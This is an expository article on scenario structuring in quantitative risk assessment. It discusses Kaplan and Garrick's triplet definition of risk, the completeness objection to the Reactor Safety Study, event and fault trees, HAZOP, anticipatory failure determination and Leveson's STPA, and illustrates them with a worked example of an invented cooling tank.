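# Scenario structuring and the completeness of risk scenario sets

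## Risk as a list of scenarios, and the objection that the list is never finished

Scenario structuring is the part of a quantitative risk assessment in which analysts work out what could go wrong and organise the possibilities into a list. The assessment then estimates how likely each accident is and how much harm it would do, whether the subject is a power station, a space mission or a policy. The techniques came from the American defence and space programmes, and engineers applied them on a large scale to nuclear reactors in the 1970s. Every number in the assessment belongs to an entry on the list, so an accident missing from the list adds nothing to the result, however likely it is. Stan Kaplan, an American risk analyst, developed a theory of how to build the list. The dispute over whether anyone can ever finish such a list is older than his theory.

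### Three questions and a set of triplets

The theory starts from the definition of risk that Kaplan and Garrick (1981) gave in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. The paper appeared in the first issue of the Society for Risk Analysis's journal, when the word "risk" had no agreed meaning. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the society set up a committee to define it. The committee gave up after four years and suggested that each author choose a definition and explain it clearly.

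Kaplan and Garrick separate risk from hazard. A hazard is a source of danger, and it simply exists; risk includes the likelihood that the source will turn into actual harm. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in a liner. To analyse a risk is therefore to ask how the future will turn out if somebody takes a certain course of action, and they break that into three questions:

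1. What can happen? (That is, what can go wrong?)
2. How likely is it to happen?
3. If it does happen, what are the consequences?

One answer to all three is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. The risk is the set of all the triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

The curly brackets mean "the set of". On this definition the risk is the whole table, not a figure computed from it. Kaplan and Garrick reject the common formula "probability times consequence" because it can give very different dangers the same value. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a thousand people and a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing one person both come to 0.001 expected deaths, though few people would call them the same risk.

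The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its report number, WASH-1400, calculated the health effects of 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and number of people exposed. The table groups the worse outcomes into three bands by the number of people killed soon after the accident. Each label in the first column stands for the many combinations in that band.

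| Scenario (s) | Likelihood per reactor per year (p) | Early deaths (x) |
|---|---|---|
| Core melt, limited public exposure | about 1 in 4.3 million | 10 to 99 |
| Core melt, wide public exposure | about 1 in 11 million | 100 to 999 |
| Core melt, very wide public exposure | 1 in 100 million | 1,000 or more |

Any entry an analyst is likely to write in a scenario list is a category of events. Kaplan and Garrick's example, "pipe break", covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. They require the categories to be mutually exclusive, so that no event appears in more than one.

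The reactor figures show the error that overlapping scenarios cause. The study published the chance of 10 or more deaths (1 in 3 million), of 100 or more (1 in 10 million) and of 1,000 or more (1 in 100 million). An analyst who entered these as three scenarios and added them up would count an accident with 2,000 deaths three times, and would put the chance of 10 or more deaths a third too high. The table avoids this by using separate bands, so its first two likelihoods are differences between successive published figures. Adding the bands' probabilities, starting from the most severe scenario, gives the risk curve, which shows the probability of damage at least as great as each level.

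Kaplan and Garrick also distinguish frequency, the measurable outcome of repeated trials (real or imagined), from probability, a numerical measure of someone's state of knowledge. The reactor analysts needed probability in this sense because they had no core melt to count in about 200 reactor-years of commercial operation.

If probability depends on what a person knows, so does the list of scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who did not know that some people had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching into the mailbox was not risky, while anyone who knew about the snake would have said it was. They conclude that risk is relative to the observer, and they are willing to call a table the risk if it contains all the scenarios its makers can think of. By that definition, the man made no mistake, even though his table omitted the snake.

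### The objection to the Reactor Safety Study

Critics raised this gap between the list and the world as an objection to WASH-1400, a study of reactor accidents sponsored by the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history, Atomic Energy Commission officials wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the work, which took 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars. His team traced thousands of accident paths, forwards from an initial failure and backwards from an unwanted event to its causes. They put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and concluded that non-nuclear accidents and natural disasters were about 10,000 times more likely than a hundred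 reactors to kill large numbers of people.

The reception was harsh. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* lists unsound risk comparisons, incomplete data, flawed calculations and too little peer review among the complaints, and the Commission eventually disavowed the report's executive summary. Better data and more careful arithmetic could answer most of these complaints, but one criticism would apply even to a perfectly executed study. Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase it in the voice of an unnamed critic, who argues roughly as follows. A risk analysis is a list of scenarios. The real list is infinite, and any analysis is finite, so every analysis is incomplete. The critic is worried about the scenarios the analysts did not think of, and will never be satisfied by careful work on the others.

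Rasmussen's team had anticipated this difficulty. They admitted that they could not prove they had considered every accident sequence that contributes to public risk, but argued that they were unlikely to have missed an important one. They reasoned that a large release requires the fuel to melt, and that engineers know which physical phenomena can melt it, so even an unforeseen accident would have to involve one of a few known phenomena. This is a serious argument that narrows what can be missing, but it does not establish how many accident sequences could lead to each phenomenon.

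One such route came to light during the study. After the team circulated a draft in August 1974, an electrical fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant disabled a number of systems of two reactors at once. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), the team conceded that the draft had considered large electrical fires only qualitatively. When they quantified the risk, the fire's potential to melt a core came to about 20 per cent of the probability from all the other causes they had identified, which they judged too little to change the results significantly. Both sides could cite the episode, since the analysts had omitted a real danger but found that including it made little difference to the total.

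The official reviewers, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), accepted the critic's premise in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. They called mathematical completeness conceptually impossible for the event trees and fault trees on which the study rested. They added that any calculation made this way stays open to revision and to doubt about what it omits. The dispute is therefore mainly about what follows from the list being unfinished.

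### The reply that every option has an unfinished list

Kaplan and Garrick grant that the critic has a valid point about risk analysis. What they deny is the conclusion the critic wants to draw from it, that society should not build nuclear reactors. Their first reply, with its steps separated, is this:

1. Declining to build reactors is itself a decision, and it commits society to some other course, whether another source of power or doing without.
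2. That other course must also undergo a risk analysis.
3. The second analysis will be a finite list as well, with the same inherent limitation.
4. A limitation that applies to every branch of a decision cannot be a reason to prefer one branch to another.

Incompleteness in itself, they conclude, is no argument against reactors.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, and they fit Kaplan and Garrick's general view of risk. Kaplan and Garrick say that no risk is acceptable in isolation, and that people accept risks for the benefits that come with them, after comparing their options. The third step is also right, for the same reason that the critic was right about WASH-1400. The problem is in the fourth step, because the conclusion requires all lists to be incomplete to roughly the same extent, and that does not follow from the fact that every list is incomplete.

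A little algebra shows how close. Suppose, for the sake of simplicity, that a single number such as expected deaths per year can stand for a risk. (Kaplan and Garrick warn that any such reduction throws away a great deal of information.) Let option A have listed risk L(A) and unlisted risk U(A), and likewise for option B. Suppose the lists favour A, so that L(A) is smaller than L(B). A really is the safer option only if L(A) + U(A) is less than L(B) + U(B), which is to say

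U(A) − U(B) < L(B) − L(A)

The unlisted risks of two options can differ without changing which option is safer, as long as the difference is smaller than the gap between their listed risks. If A's listed risk is 1 and B's is 3, A is safer overall unless its unlisted risk is at least 2 higher than B's. If the listed risks are equal, the unlisted risks alone determine which option is safer. The reply is therefore weaker the closer the listed risks are.

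In the Reactor Safety Study, reactors looked far safer than almost everything they were compared with, but their accident probabilities were calculated, while many of those for non-nuclear events came from historical records. A record of air crashes includes crashes whose causes no engineer foresaw, whereas a calculated probability includes only the causes somebody listed. Records also miss disasters too rare to have happened yet, but for accidents that do happen, the omissions are almost entirely in the nuclear figures. The comparison also included air crashes and dam failures, which, except for failures of hydroelectric dams, are not risks a country would take on by giving up reactors. Three years later, Lewis and colleagues were still recommending that the government assess the risks of other ways of generating electricity, so the second list that the reply relies on did not yet exist.

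A new technology can also be expected to have more unlisted risk than an old one, because unforeseen accidents come to light over years of operation and analysts can then add them to the list. A short record without such accidents is weak evidence that the list is complete. By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for a total of about 300 reactor-years. An unlisted route to a core melt with a chance of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year would triple the estimate in WASH-1400, yet the chance that it would have appeared in 300 reactor-years is only about 3 per cent. In a technology with 100,000 unit-years of operation, an equally likely failure would almost certainly have appeared.

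The reviewers disagreed about how much the reactor list might be missing. Some argued that no important new sequence had been found since publication, and that precursors of major accidents might have begun to appear by then. They concluded that unidentified sequences would raise the estimate by a small factor at most. Others admitted they still worried that something would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method on a system this complex to show, with high confidence, that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by operating experience.

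Rasmussen's team offered some support for the link with age while making a different point. They observed that cars and aircraft generally became safer per unit as manufacturers built more of them and gained experience, and used this to explain why nobody should predict the risk in 2000 by multiplying the risk of a 1975 reactor by a thousand. The evidence is indirect, because accident rates also fall when engineers fix dangers they already knew about. A new technology can also get closer scrutiny than an old one. Rasmussen's team analysed many potential failures that nobody had examined before, while an old industry may never have been assessed at all.

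The reply defeats the absolute form of the critic's objection, because someone who never trusts an unfinished list can never choose anything, including the status quo. It leaves open the more modest complaint that one list is probably less complete than another, which a decision-maker can act on. Kaplan and Garrick seem to have thought more was needed, since they immediately amend the definition to add a residual category for all scenarios not otherwise included.

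### The complete set

By the time Kaplan addressed the society's annual meeting in 1996, in the talk published the following year, completeness had entered the notation itself:

R = {⟨Sᵢ, Lᵢ, Xᵢ⟩}_c

Lᵢ, for likelihood, replaces pᵢ, so an analyst can enter a frequency, a probability, or a probability distribution over a frequency. The small c stands for "complete", because risk is now the complete set of triplets. Its scenarios are departures from S₀, the success scenario in which everything goes as planned.

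The subscript changes what an analyst may claim. Under the 1981 definition, a table of all the scenarios its makers could think of was the risk. Under the new definition, the risk is the complete set, so such a table is an attempt to list that set and may be incomplete, as the table of the man with the mailbox was. Taken literally, the new definition requires what the critic and the reviewers had both called impossible, but Kaplan softens it in the same sentence by saying that the aim is to know all the possible scenarios, "or at least all the important ones".

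Lewis and colleagues had already tried to set a threshold for importance, counting an omission as significant if it would change the overall risk by a factor of two or more. By that standard, analysts may leave out thousands of minor sequences, provided that together they add up to less than the risk already on the list. This condition is hard to check, because judging a scenario unimportant requires at least a rough estimate of its likelihood and consequences, and no such estimate exists for a scenario that nobody has thought of.

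## The success scenario and departures from it

Kaplan told the 1996 meeting that the first step in a risk assessment is to write down a very clear description of S₀, the scenario in which nothing goes wrong. The search for other scenarios starts from there, but he called finding them part science and "a large part art".

### S₀ as a trajectory

Kaplan pictures the success scenario, S₀, as a trajectory through the system's state space. A state is a description of the system at one moment, the state space is the set of all states the system could be in, and a trajectory is the path it follows from state to state over time. A risk scenario follows S₀ until some point, then leaves it. Kaplan calls what happens at that point the "initiating event" and the state in which the scenario finishes the "end state".

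Take a small invented plant. A tank holds a liquid that gives off heat as its ingredients react, and a main pump pushes cooling water through a jacket around the tank. If the liquid reaches 70 °C, a battery-powered alarm sounds and an operator starts a backup pump. At 90 °C the liquid boils, and toxic vapour escapes through a relief valve. The analysts write S₀ like this:

> The operator fills the tank and starts the main pump. The main pump runs for eight hours, and the liquid stays between 50 and 60 °C. The operator then drains the tank. The alarm never sounds and the backup pump never runs.

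A state of this system consists of the temperature, the flow of water, which pumps are running and whether the alarm is sounding. Three hours into S₀, the liquid might be at 55 °C, with full flow, the main pump on, the backup off and the alarm silent. If the main pump then stops, the flow drops to zero and the system leaves S₀. But the liquid is still at 55 °C, so an analyst who tracked only the temperature would date the departure later, when the liquid passed 60 °C. The point where a scenario begins therefore depends on which variables the analysts include in the state.

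### Trees drawn from either end

One initiating event can lead to many end states, depending on what happens next, so Kaplan draws a tree of scenarios from it, which engineers call an event tree. For the tank, suppose the main pump stops once in ten years on average, the alarm fails to sound one time in 100, the operator does not respond to it one time in 50, and the backup pump fails to start one time in 20. Multiplying the frequency of pump stoppages by the probabilities along a branch gives the frequency of that scenario.

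| What follows when the main pump stops | Frequency per year | End state |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds, operator responds, backup starts | 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.09217 | Tank cools again |
| Alarm sounds, operator responds, backup does not start | 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.00485 | Vapour escapes |
| Alarm sounds, operator does not respond | 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.00198 | Vapour escapes |
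| Alarm does not sound | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00100 | Vapour escapes |

The three harmful rows add up to 0.00783 releases a year, or about one every 128 years. The harmless row is also a departure from S₀, because the backup pump does not run in S₀.

Analysts can also start from an end state they care about and work backwards to whatever could produce it. Kaplan calls the result an incoming tree, and engineers call it a fault tree. Vapour escapes if the liquid reaches 90 °C, which happens if the reaction gives off more heat than the water carries away. Either the liquid is producing too much heat, perhaps because the operator added a double dose of an ingredient, or the jacket is getting too little water. The jacket gets too little water if neither pump is running, or if something such as a closed valve is blocking the pipe that both pumps feed. Neither pump runs if both have broken down or a power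 cut has stopped them.

The two trees overlap, but each leads to scenarios that the other leaves out.

| Scenario | Event tree from "main pump stops" | Fault tree for "vapour escapes" |
|---|---|---|
| Main pump breaks down and backup does not start | Found | Found |
| Power cut stops both pumps | Hidden inside "main pump stops" | Found |
| Closed valve blocks the water from both pumps | Missed | Found |
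| Double dose of an ingredient overheats the liquid | Missed | Found |
| Main pump restarts while the backup is running, and the extra pressure bursts the jacket | Found, if the analysts keep asking what happens next | Missed, because no vapour escapes |

The power cut shows how much a hidden scenario can matter. The event tree covers it only as one of the ways the main pump can stop, and the calculation gives the backup pump a 95 per cent chance of starting whatever the cause. If one stoppage in five comes from a power cut, and a power cut always disables the backup as well, vapour escapes once in about 38 years, more than three times as often as calculated from the tree.

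Drawing more trees narrows the gap. An event tree that started from "valve closed" would include the blocked pipe, and a fault tree for "jacket bursts" would include the two pumps running together. But analysts need a list of initiating events before they can draw event trees and a list of end states before they can draw fault trees, and drawing the trees does not produce either list. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, acknowledged that different methods can yield different sets of scenarios for the same problem.

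A third option in Kaplan's talk is to pick a middle state and draw trees in both directions. For the tank, "no water in the jacket" is a natural choice. The backward tree leads to the breakdowns, the power cut and the closed valve, and the forward tree leads to the alarm, the operator and the vapour. This saves labour because the analysts draw the shared future once instead of once for every cause. It can also mislead them, because what happens next may depend on the cause. Starting the backup pump helps if the main pump has broken down, but does nothing if a valve is shut. The method is safe only if the description of the middle state includes everything about the past that still affects what can happen next.

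### Asking about parts, conditions and sabotage

Trees organise scenarios that people have already suggested. Engineers have developed systematic sets of questions to help people think of scenarios, and two of the most common sets cover different subjects.

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team asks how each component could fail and what would follow. The main pump could, for example, stop, leak or run slowly. The backup pump's main failure mode is not starting, which has no effect on its own because the backup never runs in S₀. It becomes dangerous when the main pump has also stopped, and a team that considers one failure at a time can easily miss that combination.

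In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team asks how operating conditions could deviate from what the designers intended. They combine a quantity, such as the flow of cooling water, with guide words such as "no", "less", "more" and "reverse". Considering "less flow" leads them to the half-closed valve, even if every component is working properly. HAZOP is close to Kaplan's scheme, with the design intention as S₀ and each deviation as a departure from it. It also has the same weakness, since the team can only consider deviations from intentions that somebody has stated.

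Anticipatory failure determination (AFD) inverts the question, so that the analyst asks, in Kaplan's wording, "If I wanted to make something go wrong, how could I do it?" This makes failure an invention problem, the kind TRIZ was designed to solve. TRIZ, the Russian acronym for the theory of inventive problem solving, is a body of methods that Genrich Altshuller and his associates developed for defining technical problems and devising solutions. *Applying the Anticipatory Failure Determination at a Very Early Stage* (Chybowski, Gawdzińska and Souchkov, 2018) traces the inverted question to the "opposite experiment" of Voluslav Mitrofanov, a founder of the Leningrad University of Technical Creativity. His student Boris Zlotin turned it into "subversion analysis" in 1977 and developed it with Alla Zusman in the 1980s. It became known as AFD in the United States.

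Kaplan later wrote a book with Zlotin, Zusman and Svetlana Visnepolschi that combined AFD with scenario structuring. Domb (2000), in *Book Review*, describes the book's two versions of AFD. In AFD-1, analysts explain a past failure by looking for a way to make it happen every time, then testing their answer by experiment. In AFD-2, they look for failures that have not happened yet. They write the success scenario, invert it, and note the obvious ways to cause harm. Next, they inventory the available resources, including materials, energy, space, time and information, and try to build failures out of them. After that, they look for ways to make the harm worse and to hide it.

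Hiding the harm is the most original step, and it is useful for the tank. A saboteur who wanted a release would do better to disable the backup pump and wait, because attacking the main pump first would sound the alarm and start the backup. Nothing in S₀ requires the backup to run, so its failure could go unnoticed for months, until the main pump next broke down and caused a release. Rust could also disable the backup. The event tree did include a backup pump that fails to start, but only as a one-in-twenty chance. Asking the inverted question shows that the backup may have failed months earlier, which a weekly test run could catch.

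Ungvari argues in *The Anticipatory Failure Determination Fact Sheet* that ordinary failure analysis follows the designers' intentions, with the same mindset that produced the design, and that engineers dislike admitting that their designs are prone to fail. This is plausible, but the fact sheet promotes a method that a company was selling as software. It rates AFD "good to excellent" for thoroughness and FMEA "fair to good", but gives no results from applying both to the same system.

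The worked example by Chybowski and colleagues is more informative, though it cannot settle the matter either. They applied a later variant of AFD to a proposed device that would heat a ship's hull below the waterline, surrounding it with steam bubbles to reduce drag. They listed 18 potential failures and scored each on eight criteria. Flooding inside the hull ranked first. The list also includes the death of a person or animal that enters the steam bubbles, which can happen even when the heaters work perfectly. But the device was still a concept, so there was no operating record to check for failures missing from the list.

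### When the success scenario is hard to write

The discussion so far has assumed that the analysts know what S₀ is. Kaplan calls it both the "as planned" scenario and the "success" scenario, but an operation can go as planned without being a success. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the example of a chemical plant that makes its chemicals very reliably while occasionally or continuously releasing toxic material into its surroundings. Similarly, suppose the tank's cooling water runs off warm into a river and kills fish during every batch. Each batch still goes exactly as planned, so an analyst has no departure from S₀ to find.

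One remedy is to enter S₀ in the table of risks with its own likelihood and consequences. Kaplan's diagram of the definition includes the as-planned scenario in the set of triplets, so the dead fish would appear there as a near certainty. The other remedy is to define success more strictly. Leveson separates a plant's mission, which is to produce chemicals, from the constraints on how it may do so, such as not exposing bystanders to toxins. If S₀ has to satisfy both, a plan that kills fish is not a success scenario, and the design has to change. Kaplan's own usage is compatible with this. When he fits animal toxicity tests into his framework, S₀ is that the animal stays healthy, which is a condition on the outcome rather than a plan.

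A different difficulty is that a real system has many acceptable courses. No two batches follow exactly the same temperature curve, and if S₀ were a single line through the state space, every batch would be a departure. The description of the tank already avoids this by allowing anything between 50 and 60 °C. In general, let A(t) be the set of states that the analysts accept at time t, and let x(t) be the state the system is actually in. A run that lasts until time T is a success if

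x(t) ∈ A(t) for every t from 0 to T

and a risk scenario begins at the first moment when this stops being true. S₀ is then a corridor and not a line.

The width of the corridor is a matter of judgment. If it is very narrow, the analysts must handle thousands of harmless departures. If it is wide enough to count running on the backup pump as normal, a stopped main pump is no longer a departure, and the plant can run for weeks with no pump in reserve before any listed scenario begins.

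The choice of S₀ also affects who appears to have caused an accident. Leveson argues that the selection of an initiating event is arbitrary, because an investigator could always add an earlier one. Her example is the friendly-fire shootdown of a US Army helicopter over the Iraqi no-fly zone in 1994. The official report includes the pilots' failure to change to the required radio frequency when they entered the zone. According to an independent account, the American commander had made an exception for helicopters, so the pilots were following orders. Kaplan's scheme determines where the scenario begins, but only after somebody has chosen an S₀. The pilots departed from an S₀ based on the written procedure but not from one based on their orders, and with the latter an analyst would have to look for the departure elsewhere.

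The hardest conditions to include are those that nobody thinks to write down. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) reconstructs the 2014 explosion of a reactor at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, which happened while operators were restarting the reactor after replacing the catalyst. The procedure was to warm the reactor with ethylbenzene, which everybody believed would not react with the catalyst. That had been true of the original catalyst, but its composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the test. The two reacted and produced gas. An automatic system then closed the route to the flare to keep liquid out of it, as designed, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it.

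Any description of a successful restart would have said that the operators warm the reactor with ethylbenzene. To help an analyst, it would also have had to state the assumption that ethylbenzene does not react with the catalyst, and people seldom write down what they take for granted. The new catalyst had already led to similar incidents at other Shell plants, without an explosion, so a search of the company's records could have shown that the assumption was false.

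### Leveson's objection

Apart from the final collapse of the vessels, no physical safety device at Moerdijk failed. Based on cases like this, Leveson objects that traditional methods assume accidents come from chains of failures or deviations, whereas accidents in complex systems often come from interactions between parts that are all working as specified.

*A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety* (Leveson and Stephanopoulos, 2014) describes the case closest to the tank, a batch reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water into the reactor. Its specification required it to sound an alarm and leave the controls as they were if a fault appeared anywhere in the plant. The computer had just added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It left the controls as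 they were, with the water still at a low rate, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Every part, including the software, had done what its specification required, so more reliable parts would not have helped.

The invented tank can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the engineers notice that running two pumps together could burst the jacket, so they add an interlock that prevents the backup from starting while the main pump is turning. A manager then installs a timer that slows the main pump at night to save electricity. During the first night batch, the slow pump delivers too little water, the alarm sounds, and the operator presses the button, but the interlock blocks the backup because the main pump is still turning. Vapour escapes, yet an FMEA team that checks the pump, timer, alarm and interlock for failures will find none. A fault tree would also miss this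 scenario if its only entry for the backup not starting were a breakdown rate. Leveson and Stephanopoulos make a similar complaint about fault trees that contain a box labelled "Software Fails".

The objection is strong against methods that count only broken parts. It is weaker against HAZOP, as Leveson partly accepts, because a team that asks about "less flow" has a fair chance of reaching the slow pump. It is weaker still against Kaplan's definition, because S₀ describes what the whole system does and the definition does not require a departure to begin with a broken part. Control Global's *Lessons from Texas City*, drawing on Leveson's account, reports that the missing condition for the English reactor was that water must be flowing into the condenser whenever the computer adds catalyst to the reactor. If S₀ includes this condition, the analysts can ask what would make it false. They can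 then discover that any alarm at the wrong moment would freeze the water flow at its current rate, even if they do not foresee the gearbox alarm.

A richer S₀ does answer part of the objection, but analysts face a trade-off between general and specific conditions when they enrich it. A general condition, such as "the liquid never boils", is easy to write and makes every overheating accident a departure, whatever the cause, but it gives almost no indication of how the liquid might come to boil. A specific condition, such as "the backup pump can start whenever the flow is too low", points directly to the interlock, but thinking of that condition is already most of the discovery. The definition can therefore include Leveson's accidents without helping anybody find them in advance.

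Another part of her objection concerns probability. Leveson and Thomas (2018) say in the *STPA Handbook* that calculating the probability of a chain of events requires the events to be random in a statistical sense, and that software and people do not satisfy this assumption. This is a reason not to treat a programming error as a random failure, like that of a worn bearing. It is a weaker objection to Kaplan, because a probability in his sense can describe what somebody knows about whether a program contains a dangerous instruction.

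The other part concerns accidents that develop gradually. At Bhopal, the vent scrubber, flare tower, refrigeration system and alarms were all out of action during the accident. Multiplying their separate failure rates would have made this combination look almost impossible, but Leveson and Stephanopoulos attribute it to financial and other pressures that had led the plant to cut maintenance, switch equipment off and hire less qualified staff. An analyst can still describe this as a departure from S₀, but would find it harder to say when the departure began or to name an initiating event that would have prompted anybody to act.

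### Searching through control actions

Leveson's alternative is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. It has four steps. The analysts identify the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands to which part of the system and what feedback comes back. They look for commands that could be unsafe, and finally for the reasons why a controller might give them. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four kinds of unsafe control action, and the command to run the backup pump can illustrate all of them:

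- **Not given when needed:** the main pump has stopped and the operator does not start the backup.
- **Given when unsafe:** the operator starts the backup while the main pump is at full speed, and the jacket bursts.
- **Given too early or too late:** the operator starts the backup when the liquid is already about to boil.
- **Stopped too soon or applied too long:** the operator switches the backup off when the alarm goes quiet, although the main pump is still not working.

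Switching off the backup too soon is a new mistake. The alarm responds to temperature, so it goes silent when the liquid has cooled, but an operator could easily think the silence means the main pump is running again. The original S₀ doesn't point to this mistake, because the backup never runs in S₀ and nobody has to decide when to stop it. The analysts could have found it with an event tree if they had kept asking what happens after the tank cools.

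STPA can fit within Kaplan's theory. The losses and hazards identified in its first step define what success excludes, and its later steps are a way to look for departures from success. Leveson and Thomas write that in all of the many comparisons with traditional methods, STPA found every causal scenario the others did and many more. They mostly cite presentations at MIT's own workshops on the method, and Leveson has since written that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist and that the published ones have methodological weaknesses.

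The comparison she considers the most scientific, by Jamal and colleagues in 2022, used a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertilizer plant. An experienced HAZOP team had studied the system before it went into operation and recommended 436 actions, but did not identify the need to cut off a seal gas supply valve when another unit, the methanator, shut down. This omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team with less than half the people, less than half the time and no knowledge of the fire identified its causes and the measures that would have prevented it.

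That is a success, since the team used only information available before the plant started up. But the plant seems to have been included because it had an accident that HAZOP had missed, so HAZOP could not have done better than STPA on that accident. A fair test would also include plants where HAZOP had identified the hazard, to see whether STPA teams would identify it too.

*Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026), a paper from the MIT group's website, accepts that it is usually impossible to predict every accident scenario in a complex system, but argues that engineers who analyse the hazards thoroughly can still prevent whole classes of accidents. It suggests, for example, replacing hazardous materials with harmless ones. If engineers fill the tank with a liquid that gives off no toxic vapour, they remove every scenario that ends in a toxic release, including those no analyst has listed.

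## The scenario space and its partition

The event tree and the fault tree for the cooling tank gave different lists of what could go wrong at the same plant. Engineers can draw both, but the difference is harder to reconcile with a definition of risk that includes the list, because the plant then seems to have a different risk under each method of analysis. Kaplan and colleagues revised the definition in 2001 to remove this difficulty.

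### Why the definition changed

Kaplan's subscript c already required the set of triplets to be complete, but more than one set can meet that requirement. Suppose one analyst lists the tank's vapour releases in three rows, as the event tree did, and a second writes a single row, "main pump stops and vapour escapes", with a frequency equal to the sum of the three. Both lists cover the same releases. But because one set has three members and the other has one, they are different sets, and the definition, taken literally, implies that the analysts have found two different risks.

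The problem emerged when Kaplan and colleagues tried to fit hierarchical holographic modeling, Haimes's method of describing one system from several perspectives, into the theory. They consider the variation between methods conceptually awkward but harmless in practice. To remedy it, they define risk in terms of a "true" set of scenarios that is native to the problem, instead of the list a particular method produces, and treat every method's list as an approximation to that set. In *The Starr/Garrick Special Symposium on Quantitative Risk Assessment*, a summary of a meeting that Kaplan and Haimes also attended, Garrick (2001) explains that the refinements then under way were mainly meant to make the definition more rigorous and more responsive to scientific scrutiny.

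The variation is harmless for the two analysts above because their lists add up to the same total, but it can do harm when lists differ in what they cover. For instance, an owner who relied on the tank's event tree would have underestimated the releases caused by power cuts. Such a table could still count as the risk under the 1981 definition, but under the refined one it is a poor approximation of it.

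An early form of this idea appears in the 1981 paper. A risk curve drawn from a finite list of scenarios looks like a staircase, with one step for each scenario. Kaplan and Garrick treated the staircase as a discrete approximation to a continuous reality, and took a smooth curve drawn through it to be the actual risk. The 2001 refinement applies the same reasoning to the scenarios themselves.

### Scenarios as points, categories as areas

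*Risk and Vulnerability Analysis of Complex Systems*, a Swedish thesis, restates the refined definition in symbols:

R = {⟨S_α, L_α, X_α⟩}_c, α ∈ A

Each S_α is a single course of events in unlimited detail, L_α is its likelihood, and X_α is its consequences. The label α identifies one scenario, and A is the set of all labels. Together, the scenarios make up the scenario space S_A, which the thesis calls the risk space.

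The space is infinite because one can always add detail to a description. "The main pump stops" could become "the main pump stops three hours into the batch", and then "with the liquid at 55.1 °C". According to the thesis, A is also non-denumerable, so even an endless numbered list could not include every member. Such a list could not even include every possible temperature between 50 and 60 °C.

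To picture the space, imagine a flat surface on which each dot is one infinitely detailed scenario. Anything a person can write in a finite number of words is an area of that surface, because many detailed courses of events fit the same words. Analysts divide the surface into areas, and this division is a partition, P. The version of the definition that they can actually use is

R_P = {⟨S_i, L_i, X_i⟩}_P

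where each S_i is an area. R_P is an approximation of R and depends on the partition. Redrawing the boundaries changes R_P but leaves R as it was, so the two analysts of the tank have different versions of R_P and the same R.

The first formula needs a small repair. If a temperature can take any value in a range and no value is specially favoured, each exact value has probability zero. L_α would then be zero for every scenario, and adding up these zeros would not give the frequency with which something goes wrong. Mathematicians usually solve this by assigning probabilities to sets of outcomes. *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis*, a set of slides about nuclear waste disposal, does this by defining a scenario as an event in a probability space, where an "event" is a set of outcomes.

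With the formula repaired this way, likelihood is defined for areas of the scenario space, but damage is still defined for individual points. Each category has one frequency but usually a range of damages, from which the analysts must choose a single figure for their table. Even a complete list can therefore give an inaccurate result.

### Complete, finite and disjoint

A working list has to be complete, meaning that every point on the surface lies in some area. The thesis requires only that some entry represent each detailed scenario, so analysts don't have to describe every one in detail. It quotes a 1999 work in which Kaplan, Visnepolschi and others advised analysts to identify the important scenarios explicitly and group the less important ones into a finite number of categories. If a region of the surface lies outside every category, its frequency is missing from every total, and the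 assessment understates the risk.

The list also has to be finite, because nobody can work through an infinite number of entries. Even a finite list can be too long to work through. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2018), in *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories*, sketch an underground repository with 12 influencing factors, including the climate, the groundwater flow and the state of the waste canister. If each factor had only three possible states, there would be 3¹², or 531,441, combinations at a single moment, and a safety assessment has to cover thousands of years.

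The set of scenarios does not always have to be finite. Tosoni and colleagues point out that when the factors are continuous variables, analysts may be able to cover the infinitely many scenarios by integration. This works if they have a formula or computer model for the damage in any scenario, because they then do not have to examine the scenarios one by one.

Finally, the categories have to be disjoint, or mutually exclusive, to avoid the double counting seen in the reactor figures. The thesis gives the example of a pipe carrying chlorine gas between two tanks, in which a hole can be 2 to 20 millimetres across. The categories 2–10, 5–15 and 15–20 millimetres count every hole between 5 and 10 millimetres twice. Their widths add up to 23 millimetres, while the full range is 18 millimetres wide, so if all sizes were equally likely, adding up the categories would overstate the frequency of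 leaks by 28 per cent.

Overlap matters less if nobody intends to add the rows together. Haimes's method produces overlapping scenarios on purpose. The resulting list is a cover of the space, and analysts can turn it into a partition by assigning each overlap to only one category. In the chlorine example, they could start the middle category at 10 millimetres instead of 5.

Overlaps are also much easier to find than omissions. A reviewer can find an overlap by comparing the rows of the table with each other, but needs information from outside the table to find an omitted scenario.

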